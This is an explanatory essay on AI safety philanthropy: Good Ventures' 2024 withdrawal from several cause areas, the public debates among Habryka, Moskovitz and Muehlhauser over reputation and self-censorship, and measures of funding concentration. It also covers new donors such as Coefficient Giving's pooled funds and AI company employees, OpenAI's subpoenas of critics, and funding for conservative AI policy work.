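- Wild animal welfare, which studies how to reduce suffering among animals living in nature.
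- The welfare of invertebrates, including farmed shrimp and insects.
- Digital minds, meaning research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. Berger described this as something Open Philanthropy's staff had wanted to explore, so here Good Ventures was mostly refusing to enter a field.
- Projects of the rationalist community, a network that grew up around the website LessWrong, tries to improve human reasoning and took up AI risk early. Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, and said that it could no longer get a grant.
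- Some research on humanity's long-term prospects ("macrostrategy") and some conservative AI advocacy.

One reader also listed gene editing, but did not know how much of it the decision covered.

### Attention, conviction and reputation

Good Ventures' official reason for withdrawing was that it had expanded quickly, every new cause took up its leaders' time, and working on so many had "stretched us too thin". It told the grantees that the decision did not reflect the value of their work. But it also said that it wanted to concentrate on strategies its leaders felt "more bought in" to, which suggests that they had doubts about the others.

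Moskovitz said much more in the comments on *[Linkpost] An update from Good Ventures*, where he complained that readers kept reducing his reasons to public relations and asked them to quote him instead of paraphrasing. Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) records that he later deleted his account, so his comments now appear without his name.

He wrote that energy, stress and political influence were "more finite than capital". His example was insect welfare, a cause that took effort even though he wasn't convinced of it. He had thought about it for a long time, still doubted that it should take priority over chickens, cows or pigs, and wanted somebody who felt strongly about it to take over. This is a disagreement on the merits, but a mild one, since he also said he thought all the areas were valuable in expectation.

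Moskovitz disagreed more sharply with the rationalists. He objected to what they call decoupling, the practice of judging one of a person's opinions separately from the rest, because he thought that in practice it made room for people with fringe views. He did not want to discover that he had "paid for the platform" of somebody he loathed. A commenter on *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures* took this to be a moral objection to tolerating racism, and suggested that people often talk about reputation in such cases to avoid a long argument about what counts as racist. The commenter admitted knowing little of the background, but the reading fits Moskovitz's words well, since a donor can object to paying for a speaker even if nobody would ever find out.

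Reputation did play a part. Moskovitz wrote that the cuts fell on areas that combined low conviction with the "highest pain potential". He said this pain went beyond reputational risk, which implies that reputational risk was part of it. At first he agreed that odd-sounding work could harm effective altruism as a whole. He wrote that research on digital minds encouraged people to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on their makers. He withdrew that comment after readers took it as a confession that he cared only about his image.

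Moskovitz had learned from experience that a donor cannot easily disown what a grantee does later. A 2019 grant for unrelated work had gone to a group that, some years afterwards, supported Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. Many people in San Francisco disliked Moskovitz for supposedly supporting Boudin, though he said he had not even voted for him, and a public clarification had helped only a little. When Moskovitz once proposed endowing an independent body to make the more unusual grants, his team told him that critics would hold him responsible for those too.

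Good Ventures does not seem to have chosen which areas to drop in order to avoid bad press. One reader pointed out that nearly all the hostile coverage of the past year had been about areas it was keeping, above all AI risk. Moskovitz answered that he came from the "less is less" school of PR. He may have meant that funding fewer projects gives critics less to attack, even if the most criticized area remains. He did not want to retreat from AI safety, which he thought deserved more of his attention.

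The exits were therefore only partly a response to the backlash. They came after the FTX collapse, Politico's investigation and the OpenAI crisis, and Moskovitz did mention that, because of FTX, outsiders saw him as one more follower of Bankman-Fried's worldview. But much of the criticism that wore him down came from effective altruists, and he explained that he meant their attacks when he wrote of reducing his "attack surface". He also spoke of anxiety about retribution for his national political work, but said he was willing to bear it. Lack of conviction could by itself explain why he stopped funding work on insects, but without the criticism he might have kept funding some of the other work he dropped.

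### From recommendation to grant

Before 2024, outsiders rarely needed to distinguish Open Philanthropy from Good Ventures. The exits made the distinction matter, because a grant has to pass through both:

1. Open Philanthropy's staff investigate a project and submit it to an internal review. Individual grantmakers never had the final word, as Berger reminded readers.
2. If the project passes, staff recommend it to a donor, usually Good Ventures. Good Ventures employed no full-time staff of its own and relied on the research of Open Philanthropy and GiveWell.
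3. Good Ventures accepts the recommendation and pays, or declines it. In Habryka's recollection it had almost never declined one.
4. If it declines, Open Philanthropy can offer the project to other donors it advises, who are also free to refuse. If they all do, the project gets nothing, however highly the staff rate it.

Most of the change happened before proposals reached Good Ventures. Berger wrote that his staff would now set a higher bar for recommending anything that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. A grantmaker may therefore drop a project early, and outsiders cannot tell whether she thought it was weak or just expected Good Ventures to reject it. Habryka told Aceso Under Glass's podcast that staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so even a good project's risk to reputation had to be *obviously* low, not just low. The hosts warned that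 the episode was one-sided. Open Philanthropy had declined an invitation to record its own episode and sent a written response.

The phrase "Open Philanthropy funds X" used to mean that its staff recommended X and Good Ventures paid. After the exits, it could also mean that the staff had found another donor for X. "Open Philanthropy won't fund X" was even harder to interpret, because it could mean that the staff thought poorly of X or that they wanted to support it but couldn't. Habryka suggested that everyone stop using the phrase. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, agreed and said his own team was still getting used to the change.

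Habryka also disputed that Good Ventures had only stopped funding some areas. He argued that, if it had, an organisation working on both AI safety and digital minds could still have received money for its AI safety work. He called the policy a "blacklist" of associations and methods, and gave the example of Lightcone, which works on AI safety but was still ineligible. Moskovitz replied that he could not know every grantee, that a more selective approach had failed, and that he had needed "broad strokes". Habryka thought this a fair description and said the original post should have been clearer about it.

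Habryka and Berger nearly agreed about the effect on Open Philanthropy. Habryka was confident that a survey of its staff would show they could no longer make a "non-trivial chunk" of their most valuable grants, and he called this a huge shift. Berger agreed that the share was "non-trivial" but said that whether the shift was "huge" was a matter of judgement.

### What happened to the grantees

The best-documented loss is that of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that carries out and funds research on wild animals' welfare. Open Philanthropy had supplied about half its budget, $2 million a year, under a grant that ran until 30 June 2026. According to the charity's *Update on the wild animal welfare funding landscape*, published later in 2024, the Navigation Fund, a foundation opened in 2023, then made a non-binding commitment to cover the affected grantees of Open Philanthropy's farm animal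 programme until the end of 2026. For Wild Animal Initiative that meant about $1 million, or six more months at the old rate. New York University's wild animal programme, whose grant was due to end in August 2025, gained about a year and a half of funding at roughly $200,000 a year.

The rescue gave Wild Animal Initiative more time, but the charity still thought it more likely than not that it would cut its spending of about $4 million a year by 40%. It hoped to keep most or all of its staff, which would mean cutting its funding for academic researchers by 50–80%. It had also hoped that Open Philanthropy would pay for new projects, such as a field trial of wildlife contraception. The only other donor it knew of that could give on a similar scale and had some interest in the work was the Navigation Fund, which would make no further grants in the field until at least 2027. The charity made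 these forecasts while appealing for donations, so they are better evidence of what it feared than of what happened.

No complete list of the rescued charities is public either. A commenter had heard that at least one of them saw being named as a beneficiary as a PR risk. If so, that grantee was protecting its own reputation by avoiding association with grants a donor had dropped.

Open Philanthropy refused to fund one of Lightcone's projects before Good Ventures' exits, so the refusal does not show how the exits affected Habryka. He had been building Lightspeed Grants, a system meant to help new donors give money away, and stopped partly because Open Philanthropy would not pay for anything at Lightcone except LessWrong. He said he had applied for the money about 14 months before the June 2024 discussion, and that the refusal came after six months of delays. He called it "not a crazy decision"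 to think Jaan Tallinn better placed to fund such work.

On 1 October 2025, Berger commented on his original post that Good Ventures was again willing to support work on digital minds, and would consider some macrostrategy and a wider range of conservative AI policy work case by case. He did not mention wild animals, invertebrates or the rationalists. One reader had thought digital minds the easiest area to mock, as millions of dollars for robots that do not exist yet. The timing would be odd if fear of ridicule had been the main reason for avoiding the subject, since Good Ventures returned to it nine months into an administration hostile to AI safety. Berger played down the change, saying that Open Philanthropy's growing work with other donors already gave it other ways to fund such projects.

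### Do grantees censor themselves?

Habryka's larger complaint is about the effect on people who kept their grants. He argues that when one donor supplies most of a field's money and worries about his reputation, everyone who might need the money has to guess what would embarrass him. The donor's staff cannot list the forbidden subjects, because the list itself would be embarrassing. Grantees see that an organisation can lose support for all its work because of one association, so even without being told to, they avoid strange questions, controversial allies and criticism of the funder. He thinks this is especially harmful in AI safety, where researchers may need to follow arguments to unpopular conclusions.

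Habryka also thinks withdrawing from such grants is bad strategy. He believes that a willingness to investigate strange ideas first attracted donors such as Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb, and that a funder who visibly gives in to threats to his reputation will receive more of them. Moskovitz, however, believed the movement had become less appealing to other funders as it took on more fringe causes. The Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, stepped in to pay for the sort of work Habryka had in mind, which gives his view some support. But Moskovitz's claim concerns donors who stayed away, who are much harder to count.

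Muehlhauser replied to such criticisms late in 2024. He wrote that people couldn't infer the reason for a refusal from the refusal itself, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. He said Open Philanthropy turned down most of what it saw, often because another funder was better placed or because it had other priorities that quarter. It had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it in major ways, including some who doubted that AI could cause a global catastrophe. Its grantees argued for conflicting policies, and several regularly criticised the leading AI companies, which he wished would happen more often. He later posted examples collected by a colleague, which mistakenly included two journalists at Vox's Future Perfect. Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect, and he corrected the error when Habryka asked.

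Muehlhauser's claim about disagreement appears to be true, and anyone can check it by comparing grant records with what the grantees have published. It rules out the simplest version of the charge, that the money buys agreement about AI. But a researcher who thinks the risk of catastrophe is exaggerated does not embarrass Moskovitz, and may even be useful to him. Testing Habryka's claim would require finding grantees who criticised Moskovitz personally, or appeared alongside people he finds repugnant, and checking whether Good Ventures renewed their grants. This test would still miss grantees who had decided to keep quiet.

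Outsiders cannot check Muehlhauser's statement that most guesses about refusals are wrong, because the reasons are in Open Philanthropy's files. Habryka's account of what grantees privately feel rests largely on conversations he cannot publish. He is also far from neutral, since he lost funding and said in the comments on *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* that he considers Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world bad, even after allowing for the limits Good Ventures imposed.

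Moskovitz conceded that his decisions had had "a chilling effect" on Open Philanthropy's staff, which he said he had not intended and would try to reduce. He was not discussing grantees, and he was accepting Habryka's impression of the staff because he did not work in their office. An anonymous survey of grantees, run by somebody with no grants to give, would be much better evidence of any effect on them.

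Good Ventures could also reduce the guessing by publishing what it will not fund and why. Moskovitz considered being more open but decided against it because he expected people to use any further detail to attack him. "So I'll choose to be less legible instead," he wrote. That may have spared him some arguments, but grantees who do not know the limits have reason to stay well within them.

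## Finding more donors and depending less on one

Wild Animal Initiative was in trouble in 2024 because one donor had supplied half its budget. Muehlhauser wrote later that year that he hoped to see several funders of AI risk work as large as Good Ventures, each with its own strengths and strategy. Few people in the field would disagree, but they want more donors for different purposes, and a change that serves one purpose may do nothing for the others:

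- Surviving the loss of a donor. The test is how much of a group's budget would disappear if its largest donor left, and how soon somebody else could replace it. The FTX Future Fund's grantees found out within days.
- Political cover. A group would like to be able to tell a hostile senator that its money does not all come from one billionaire or one movement. Who the donors are matters more than how many there are.
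- Independent decisions. If several people judge a project separately, one person's mistake or dislike cannot shut it out everywhere. The number of donors is irrelevant if they all take the same advice.

Suppose a think tank loses a $1 million grant from Good Ventures and replaces it with ten grants of $100,000 from friends of Moskovitz, all of whom follow Open Philanthropy's recommendations. The think tank could survive losing any one donor. But a critic would still call it part of Moskovitz's network, and one bad review at Open Philanthropy could still end all ten grants.

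### How Coefficient Giving brings in other donors

Each of Coefficient Giving's new funds pools money from several donors for one cause, and the staff look for the best grants in that area. A donor who would rather decide grant by grant can ask for a "menu" of recommendations. According to Coefficient Giving's *Custom grant portfolios*, these arrive monthly, quarterly or annually, and the donor can pay the grantees directly or leave the contracts, payments and reports to Coefficient Giving. The organisation is looking mainly for people who want to give more than $250,000 a year.

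Staff choose the grants made from a pooled fund, while donors given a menu choose for themselves from options the staff have selected. Berger's launch essay, *Open Philanthropy Is Now Coefficient Giving*, recommends menus for areas where a more diverse set of funders is especially important, which suggests that the organisation does not consider a pooled fund enough.

The model for the new funds was the Lead Exposure Action Fund, which tries to reduce lead poisoning in poorer countries. Open Philanthropy and GiveWell were already among the largest funders of such work when another donor independently decided to prioritize lead and suggested pooling their money. Twelve partners eventually committed more than $125 million. Philanthropy had previously spent only $10–15 million a year on the problem, so the fund brought in a lot of new money.

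Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. The team that works with those donors grew from two people to ten. About four-fifths of the money still came from the couple behind Good Ventures, and AI safety does not seem to have received much of the rest. *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, puts outside donors' giving at more than $300 million over about two years, mostly for global health. The two large pooled funds that Open Philanthropy set up before it became Coefficient Giving were for lead poisoning and economic growth.

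Tuna told the Associated Press that most of these partners were not part of the effective altruism community. Their involvement could provide some political cover, though less for an AI think tank whose own grant still comes from Good Ventures. A senator who dislikes Good Ventures is unlikely to be reassured that other donors fund other causes, such as removing lead from turmeric.

In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says of the timing that the staff spent the early years building the capacity to give away her and Moskovitz's money, and that the organisation could serve more people only as the couple approached the rate of giving they wanted. Her explanation does not involve political attacks.

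Muehlhauser came closer to citing the criticism, writing that some organisations might prefer funders without Open Philanthropy's and Good Ventures' "past or present connections to particular grantees, AI companies, etc." Politico's sources had complained about those connections a year earlier. He also thought local funders were more appropriate for some policy groups outside the United States. So the political value of other donors was at least one reason his team recommended them, even if it does not explain the funds.

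### How much still came from Good Ventures?

Muehlhauser said that Open Philanthropy was regularly advising more than 20 philanthropists besides Good Ventures on catastrophic risks. Over the previous year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from them to groups working on those risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. These donors made their own decisions and declined most of his team's recommendations. He also described Good Ventures as one of the most open and flexible AI funders that Open Philanthropy advised, so a group it turned away would often find the other donors even more selective.

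Habryka replied that Good Ventures supplied at least 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced and would probably continue to. Muehlhauser answered, "This isn't true", and added that it was specifically untrue of his own team, which worked on AI governance and policy.

They were counting different things. Muehlhauser was talking about money that moved after his colleagues recommended a grant. Habryka wanted to leave out anything the donor would have given anyway, since Open Philanthropy had not influenced it. He showed how he would do this for a pooled fund that Muehlhauser had pointed to:

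1. Donors other than Good Ventures were putting in about $20 million a year for four years.
2. Other people had helped to bring the fund about, so he gave Open Philanthropy half the credit, or $10 million a year.
3. Good Ventures was giving about $600 million a year. To reach even 5% of that, the other donors would need three such funds, and he did not know of three.

Habryka admitted that he had chosen one-half mostly because it was an obvious number. He said the share might be substantially lower than 95% in AI governance, where he knew less. He offered to bet that it was above 90% for Open Philanthropy as a whole in 2024, but Muehlhauser did not want to spend more time on the argument.

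Figures published since then allow a rough check of Habryka's number. Coefficient Giving's total rose by more than half in 2025, to just over $1 billion, so it was probably below $700 million in 2024. Other donors gave over $100 million of the 2024 total, or about 15%, and Good Ventures gave the other 85% or so. If we credit Open Philanthropy with only half of the $100 million, the other donors' share falls to about 8%, and spreading multi-year commitments over several years would lower it further. Habryka's number is therefore defensible by his method, but Muehlhauser was right to reject it as a description of where the money came from.

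The simple count is more useful to a grantee worried about losing a donor, because $200,000 from a second donor can pay its staff even if that donor would not have given without Open Philanthropy's advice. Habryka's count is better for judging how much power Open Philanthropy has over people other than Moskovitz and Tuna.

Neither count is very informative about AI in particular. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, first published under the old name, invited applicants to let it share their proposals with the other philanthropists. Granted AI, a directory of grants, reproduces a footnote estimating that these donors would together give more than $50 million to such work in 2024. The footnote put all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risk from AI at under $200 million a year, so the other donors would have supplied over a quarter of it. But a later comparison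 by Coefficient Giving put climate philanthropy at $9–15 billion in 2023, about 20 times what AI safety and security received in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI, which would make the other donors' $50 million around a tenth of the total. The two estimates may be based on different definitions of the field, and a grantee should not rely much on either.

### Counting donors and counting decisions

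A common measure of concentration shows why a long list of donors can be misleading. Write each donor's share of the money as a fraction, square the fractions, add them up, and divide 1 by the total:

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

The result, N, is the effective number of funders. N is 10 if ten donors give equal amounts, but close to 1 if one of them gives nearly everything, because squaring the shares makes small ones count for little.

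If one donor gives 95% of a field's money and another gives 5%, the squares of their shares are 0.9025 and 0.0025. These add up to 0.905, so N, which is 1 divided by that sum, is about 1.1, barely more than with a single donor. If one donor gives 50% and twenty others give 2.5% each, the large donor's square is 0.25 and the small donors' squares add 0.0125, for a total of 0.2625 and an N of about 3.8. With these 21 donors, the field is about as concentrated as one with four equal donors, and it would still lose half its money if the largest donor left.

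These numbers are based on how much each donor gives. To measure how many people decide where the money goes, the calculation has to use the share controlled by each person who chooses grants. If the large donor decides alone and the other twenty all follow one adviser, two decision-makers control half the money each, and N is 2. If all 21 donors follow the same adviser, that adviser controls all the money, and N is 1.

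Real donors rarely follow an adviser so closely. Those on Muehlhauser's list turned down most of his team's suggestions, so each could reject a bad grant. But their refusals would not help a good project that the team had failed to recommend, which would need someone else to look at it.

Effective altruists have raised the same problem about global health. After Coefficient Giving increased its 2026 commitment to GiveWell-recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, the EA Forum post *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* complained that the movement's two largest players were not independent of each other. GiveWell does its own research, but Coefficient Giving is one of its major backers.

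The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money in the field, makes it possible to try the calculation on AI safety. It lists organisations that direct money, many of which act for several donors, so it is closer to a count of decisions than of donors. Its estimates are:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
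| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |
| Others with an estimate | $19 million | $10 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share falls from 72% in 2025 to 56% in 2026, and the effective number of funders rises from about 1.8 to about 2.6. That would be a real improvement, but funding would still be more concentrated than if three funders split it equally.

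The estimates are rough. Some grants appear twice because one funder gives through another. Coefficient Giving's $400 million excludes unpublished grants and includes a fund for catastrophic risks in general. The 2026 figure assumes Longview will keep giving at its pace from the first half of the year. In his March 2026 letter, Berger warned that his organisation's AI giving might not increase dramatically that year, because some teams would be helping to start new organisations instead of making larger grants to existing ones. If that giving stayed at $400 million and the other forecasts were right, the effective number would be about 3.9.

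### Funders that make their own choices

Unlike a pool with one adviser, the Survival and Flourishing Fund has several recommenders who assess applications separately, though most of its money is Tallinn's. Having several recommenders gives an unusual project more chances to find somebody who likes it, but does little for a grantee that fears losing Tallinn's support.

The fund became more important when Good Ventures left several fields. One recommender in its 2024 round estimated that organisations Good Ventures would not support, or would support only in part, had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to receive a grant. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, which was still too little to fill the gaps. The same recommender thought groups still eligible for Good Ventures' money often got about 80% of their funding from it.

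Having several recommenders does not guarantee careful decisions. Zvi (2025), a blogger who has been a recommender three times, writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he could not seriously investigate every promising application, even though he worked well beyond the required hours. He had to rely on rules of thumb. If the other recommenders used similar rules, their judgements would be less independent than they looked.

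In 2026 Habryka announced Lightcone Commons, which uses the same method but aims to ask less of applicants and evaluators and to run four rounds a year. Its first funding came from Tallinn, Moskovitz and others. Moskovitz's contribution is surprising after his argument with Habryka over Lightcone. It lets other people choose grants that he might not want to make himself, as the independent body he once proposed would have done.

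Longview Philanthropy has grown faster. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its figure for 2024. It focuses on donors who give over $1 million a year, and helps them learn about the subject, vet grantees and assess results. It has also invited people with more than $100,000 to give to AI risk work to contact it, and it runs a public fund for everyone else. Coefficient Giving describes Longview as independent, and Longview does choose its own grants. But Open Philanthropy gave it early funding for its running costs, and FTX's Future Fund also awarded it a grant, so critics can still link it to those funders.

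Foundations outside effective altruism can offer safety groups better political cover. Schmidt Sciences, which Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund, supports academic research on AI safety, though it is more interested in AI's benefits and in making AI more capable. In October 2025, ten American foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Omidyar Network, announced a much larger effort called Humanity AI and promised it $500 million over five years. Its concerns include democracy, education, jobs and culture, which are closer to those of the academics who accused Open Philanthropy's network of crowding out attention to present harms. Support from Humanity AI could help a safety group answer those critics, but it would help less with conservatives, who have attacked the Ford Foundation for decades. A group that works only on loss of control might not fit the programme.

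The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. A co-founder of the company runs the foundation's work on "AI resilience", which covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and the effects of AI on young people. If the bulletin's $250 million estimate is right, the foundation would be the third-largest funder of AI safety in its first year. Its money would make a grantee less dependent on Moskovitz, but a group that publishes criticism of OpenAI would have reason to worry about losing its next grant. Readers would also have reason to wonder whether the group had held back criticism of the company.

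Small donors cannot replace any of these funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which took donations from the public for AI safety and related causes, made more than 820 grants between 2017 and 2026, totaling just under $35 million. Coefficient Giving now spends that much on AI in about a month. When EA Funds announced that the Long-Term Future Fund was closing, it started a replacement, the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund began with about $1 million and planned to make grants mostly under $150,000. *We're building grantmaking.ai* describes a public database of projects seeking money and a $1 million round of grants between $5,000 and $50,000.

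Small grants matter most before an organisation exists. EA Funds argues that a first $25,000 can determine whether someone tries an idea at all, and that large funders rarely make grants that small. Zvi advises individuals to back people they know personally, because large donors have probably already funded the obvious opportunities. These donors add a judgement that no adviser has made, while those who give to an expert-run fund benefit from the experts' knowledge but leave the decision to them.

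### Money from AI company staff

The largest new source of donations may be the employees of the AI companies. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026), and Anthropic was also preparing to go public. Employees can sell their shares much more easily once the shares trade publicly, though some had already sold shares through sales the companies arranged. One holder of OpenAI shares said the recommender's 2024 appeal had persuaded them to sell $200,000 more than planned to donate quickly.

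Nobody knows how much new money is coming. EA Funds cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give to all causes. Actual giving could be lower, because donors may not follow through and share prices may fall. According to Berger's launch essay, three-quarters of the wealthiest American billionaires have given away less than 5% of their fortunes. But even a small fraction of Ransohoff's lower figure would be more than the whole field of AI safety now receives.

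This money would mainly help grantees survive the loss of a donor. Hundreds of employees giving separately are unlikely to all stop at once, unless the shares that made them rich collapse. The money would protect grantees less from political attacks. In 2023 critics suspected that people close to Open Philanthropy were writing rules to suit Anthropic, and they are unlikely to be less suspicious of donors who work at Anthropic. Zvi expects some of the money to pass through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity from which a donor can recommend grants years after taking the tax deduction. Public records of these grants often list the charity and not the donor, so outsiders may not know whose money it is.

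Anton Leicht, in *The Flood*, an essay on the politics of this wealth, expects too much of it to go to too few advocacy groups. His argument has five steps:

1. Many employees will want to influence AI policy soon after they become rich.
2. Washington has only a handful of safety advocacy groups with experienced political staff and a reputation. New ones need time to recruit trusted people and test their messages.
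3. Donors will therefore either give the existing groups more than they can use well or keep their money.
4. A few rich groups with similar views are easy to describe as one interest, and therefore easy to raise money against. Opponents can cancel out their spending at a fraction of the cost.
5. A politician who cares about safety but dislikes the groups' other positions will have nowhere to turn, and may avoid the subject.

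His main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. In his summary, it would have applied the most ambitious state rules on advanced AI across the country and strengthened the federal centre that tests AI models. In exchange, it would have overridden many state AI laws. Prominent safety groups rejected it, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft but accepts that the groups had reasons to oppose it. They expected a better bill later and had promised allies in labour and child safety to defend state laws. He objects that nobody in the movement had the money and standing to argue for the draft, so the whole movement was tied to one coalition's bet.

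Leicht wants many separate organisations, with different politics and their own donors, to compete to show how best to argue for safety. He thinks future donors should say now what they would fund, and existing foundations should find founders and give them their initial funding. He admits that the best political staff will not take orders from safety funders on tactics, so a funder that wants broader influence has to give up some control.

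The case for concentration is that elections and bills are hard to win, and scattered groups may lose all of them. Leicht replies that once a group has enough money to interest politicians in an issue, further millions achieve much less. He points to a New York congressional primary in which a safety-minded candidate lost despite $19 million in spending. One race cannot establish a general rule, and the other side was also spending heavily. His more persuasive point is that nobody yet knows which AI policies would work, so a movement that commits all its resources to one policy may get it passed and then find that it doesn't work.

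Leicht is probably too optimistic about backlash. He thinks that if safety money reaches politicians of every kind, none of them will have a reason to lead the attack on it. But in 2023 critics objected because one funder's money had turned up in so many places. Ten new groups funded by employees of the same two companies could draw the same objection. Leicht replies that real disagreement between the groups would make them look less like an influence campaign. For that to work, the groups would have to oppose each other publicly on important issues, and their donors would have to keep funding them while they did.

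### Subpoenas and the question of who pays

A group with more donors also has more people to answer for. In autumn 2025, during its court fight with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to an NBC News count cited by Landymore in *OpenAI Representatives Are Going to Critics' Houses With Threats and Demands*. OpenAI had begun to accuse its critics of taking Musk's money, and Landymore presents the subpoenas as a result of that suspicion.

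OpenAI sent one of its subpoenas to Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies. He said that OpenAI wanted every text message and document related to its conversion into a for-profit company. It also asked which former employees, congressional offices and potential investors his group had spoken to. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote that the Midas Project had appeared "suddenly" around the time Musk sued OpenAI, which raised "transparency questions". Johnston answered that the group was 19 months old and had never spoken to Musk or taken funding from him, and that he would have told OpenAI so if it had asked. He added that the group had criticised Musk's AI company even more harshly.

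OpenAI had a legitimate interest in whether Musk funded its critics, because a court might have wanted to know if he had been secretly paying groups to oppose the company's restructuring while suing to stop it. That interest does not explain why OpenAI needed a list of the congressional offices a critic had visited. Requests this broad are expensive to answer and may frighten off people who spoke in confidence, whatever the company intended. They also show the limits of donors' privacy under tax law, because a group that doesn't have to publish its donors' names may still have to fight in court to keep them private.

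Johnston's denial is the clearest case of a group responding to criticism by saying whose money it had not taken. Groups have also turned down money from safety-aligned funders. Habryka recalled that the Alignment Research Center, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, avoided Open Philanthropy's grants for a time because of conflicts of interest, although it had accepted one in 2022. He also had the impression that the journalists at Future Perfect valued their financial independence from Open Philanthropy. Neither example shows a grantee giving up a donor because politicians had attacked it. Even without political pressure, a research group can have good reasons to refuse money from people it works closely with, and a newsroom from people it covers.

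The Midas Project had no tie to Musk to cut, and its difficulties continued after its denial. Weeks later, Johnston said insurance brokers were refusing to cover the group because of news reports about the subpoena.

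## Funding conservative groups and reaching Republican lawmakers

New donors could keep a think tank open, but they could not make Republicans who saw AI safety as a Democratic project listen to it. From January 2025 Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress, so Congress could not pass a safety law without them. Late in 2024, Muehlhauser had written that most people working on AI policy were left of center and had mostly left-of-center contacts, which made work with conservative audiences "especially urgent and neglected".

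Arguments about this work often run together four practices:

- A grant to a right-of-center group, meaning an organisation that presents itself as conservative.
- Conservative leadership of a nonpartisan group. The group hires somebody with a career in Republican politics or conservative media to run it or speak for it.
- Briefings by a nonpartisan grantee. Its staff or fellows advise Republican offices as well as Democratic ones, and the lawmakers get no money.
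- An alliance on one bill or statement. Organisations that disagree about most things endorse the same text, and neither pays the other.

Only a grant or a salary could buy someone's opinion. A briefing can mislead a senator who doesn't know who pays the adviser, but disclosure would fix that. An alliance requires no payment, so it doesn't suggest that a group has bought a lawmaker. For example, Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI laws, supported Senator Ted Cruz and the Trump administration in passing the Take It Down Act against nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, according to its co-director in the Washington Examiner's *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*.

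### What Good Ventures would not fund

Habryka made the broadest accusation. He wrote that, as far as he could tell from what he had heard, Open Philanthropy "does not want to fund anything that is even slightly right of center" in policy work. He blamed Moskovitz, who was active in the Democratic Party and, Habryka thought, did not want any association with the right. Habryka believed many of Open Philanthropy's staff would have loved to fund more conservatives but could not.

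He accepted that the ban did not cover explicitly bipartisan work such as Horizon's, which places fellows in both parties' offices. But he guessed that Horizon would risk losing funding if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the programme, and that a prominent Democrat could do the same without causing trouble. He gave no example of this happening.

In his first answer, Muehlhauser wrote that his team regularly recommended right-of-center work "to several funders", but did not say whether Good Ventures was one of them. A reader asked whether it was. The reader thought that a funder this important should say openly what it would not fund, so that other people could adjust their plans, but did not blame a donor for declining work that conflicted with his values.

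Muehlhauser then confirmed that there was a limit. Good Ventures had told his team "some time ago" that it did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy". He did not say which kinds. He said the boundaries were fuzzy, might shift, and were "pretty far from" the ban Habryka had described. He added that Open Philanthropy regularly offered such work to other donors.

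Habryka had therefore overstated a limit that did exist. He complained that most readers of Muehlhauser's first answer would have thought Good Ventures had no substantial objection to right-of-center grants, and that only further questions had corrected that impression. He had a point, because the first answer omitted what a conservative founder would have wanted to know when deciding whether to apply.

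### Too few proposals, or too little money?

Muehlhauser thought the limit should hardly affect anyone's plans, because there were too few suitable groups to use the money available. His team had looked for right-of-center policy groups for years and found only a few that it expected to reduce catastrophic risk enough to be worth funding. Another "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars was available for more such groups.

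Habryka did not believe this. He argued that the other donors declined most of what Open Philanthropy recommended, so losing Good Ventures meant a large cut in funding in practice and "a large negative incentive for founders" thinking of working with the right. He also thought Muehlhauser's staff had never met most of the people who could do the work well, partly because of earlier choices about what to fund. He knew of one or two conservative projects that had found money with a little involvement from Open Philanthropy, and believed the involvement had been slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his team had not rated those projects highly, and asked Habryka to send him anyone better.

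Donors can refuse most recommendations while most projects still find funding, so the refusals alone do not establish Habryka's first argument. Suppose Open Philanthropy offers a project to five donors, each of whom accepts one recommendation in five. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, so the project finds a backer about two times in three. That fits Muehlhauser's remark that his team's recommendations often led to funding in the end.

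But donors who share a dislike of partisan work will tend to refuse the same projects, so five donors are little better than one. In the example, the chance of finding a backer falls from 67% towards 20%. According to Habryka, Good Ventures had once accepted nearly everything Open Philanthropy sent it. By comparison, either figure is a real loss to a founder about to leave a safe job, and might well put some people off.

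Both men would expect a shortage of good proposals. It could arise because few able conservatives want to work on catastrophic risk from AI, or because plenty of them want to but don't apply, believing the largest donor is closed to them. Muehlhauser's staff could not tell which explanation was right from the applications they received.

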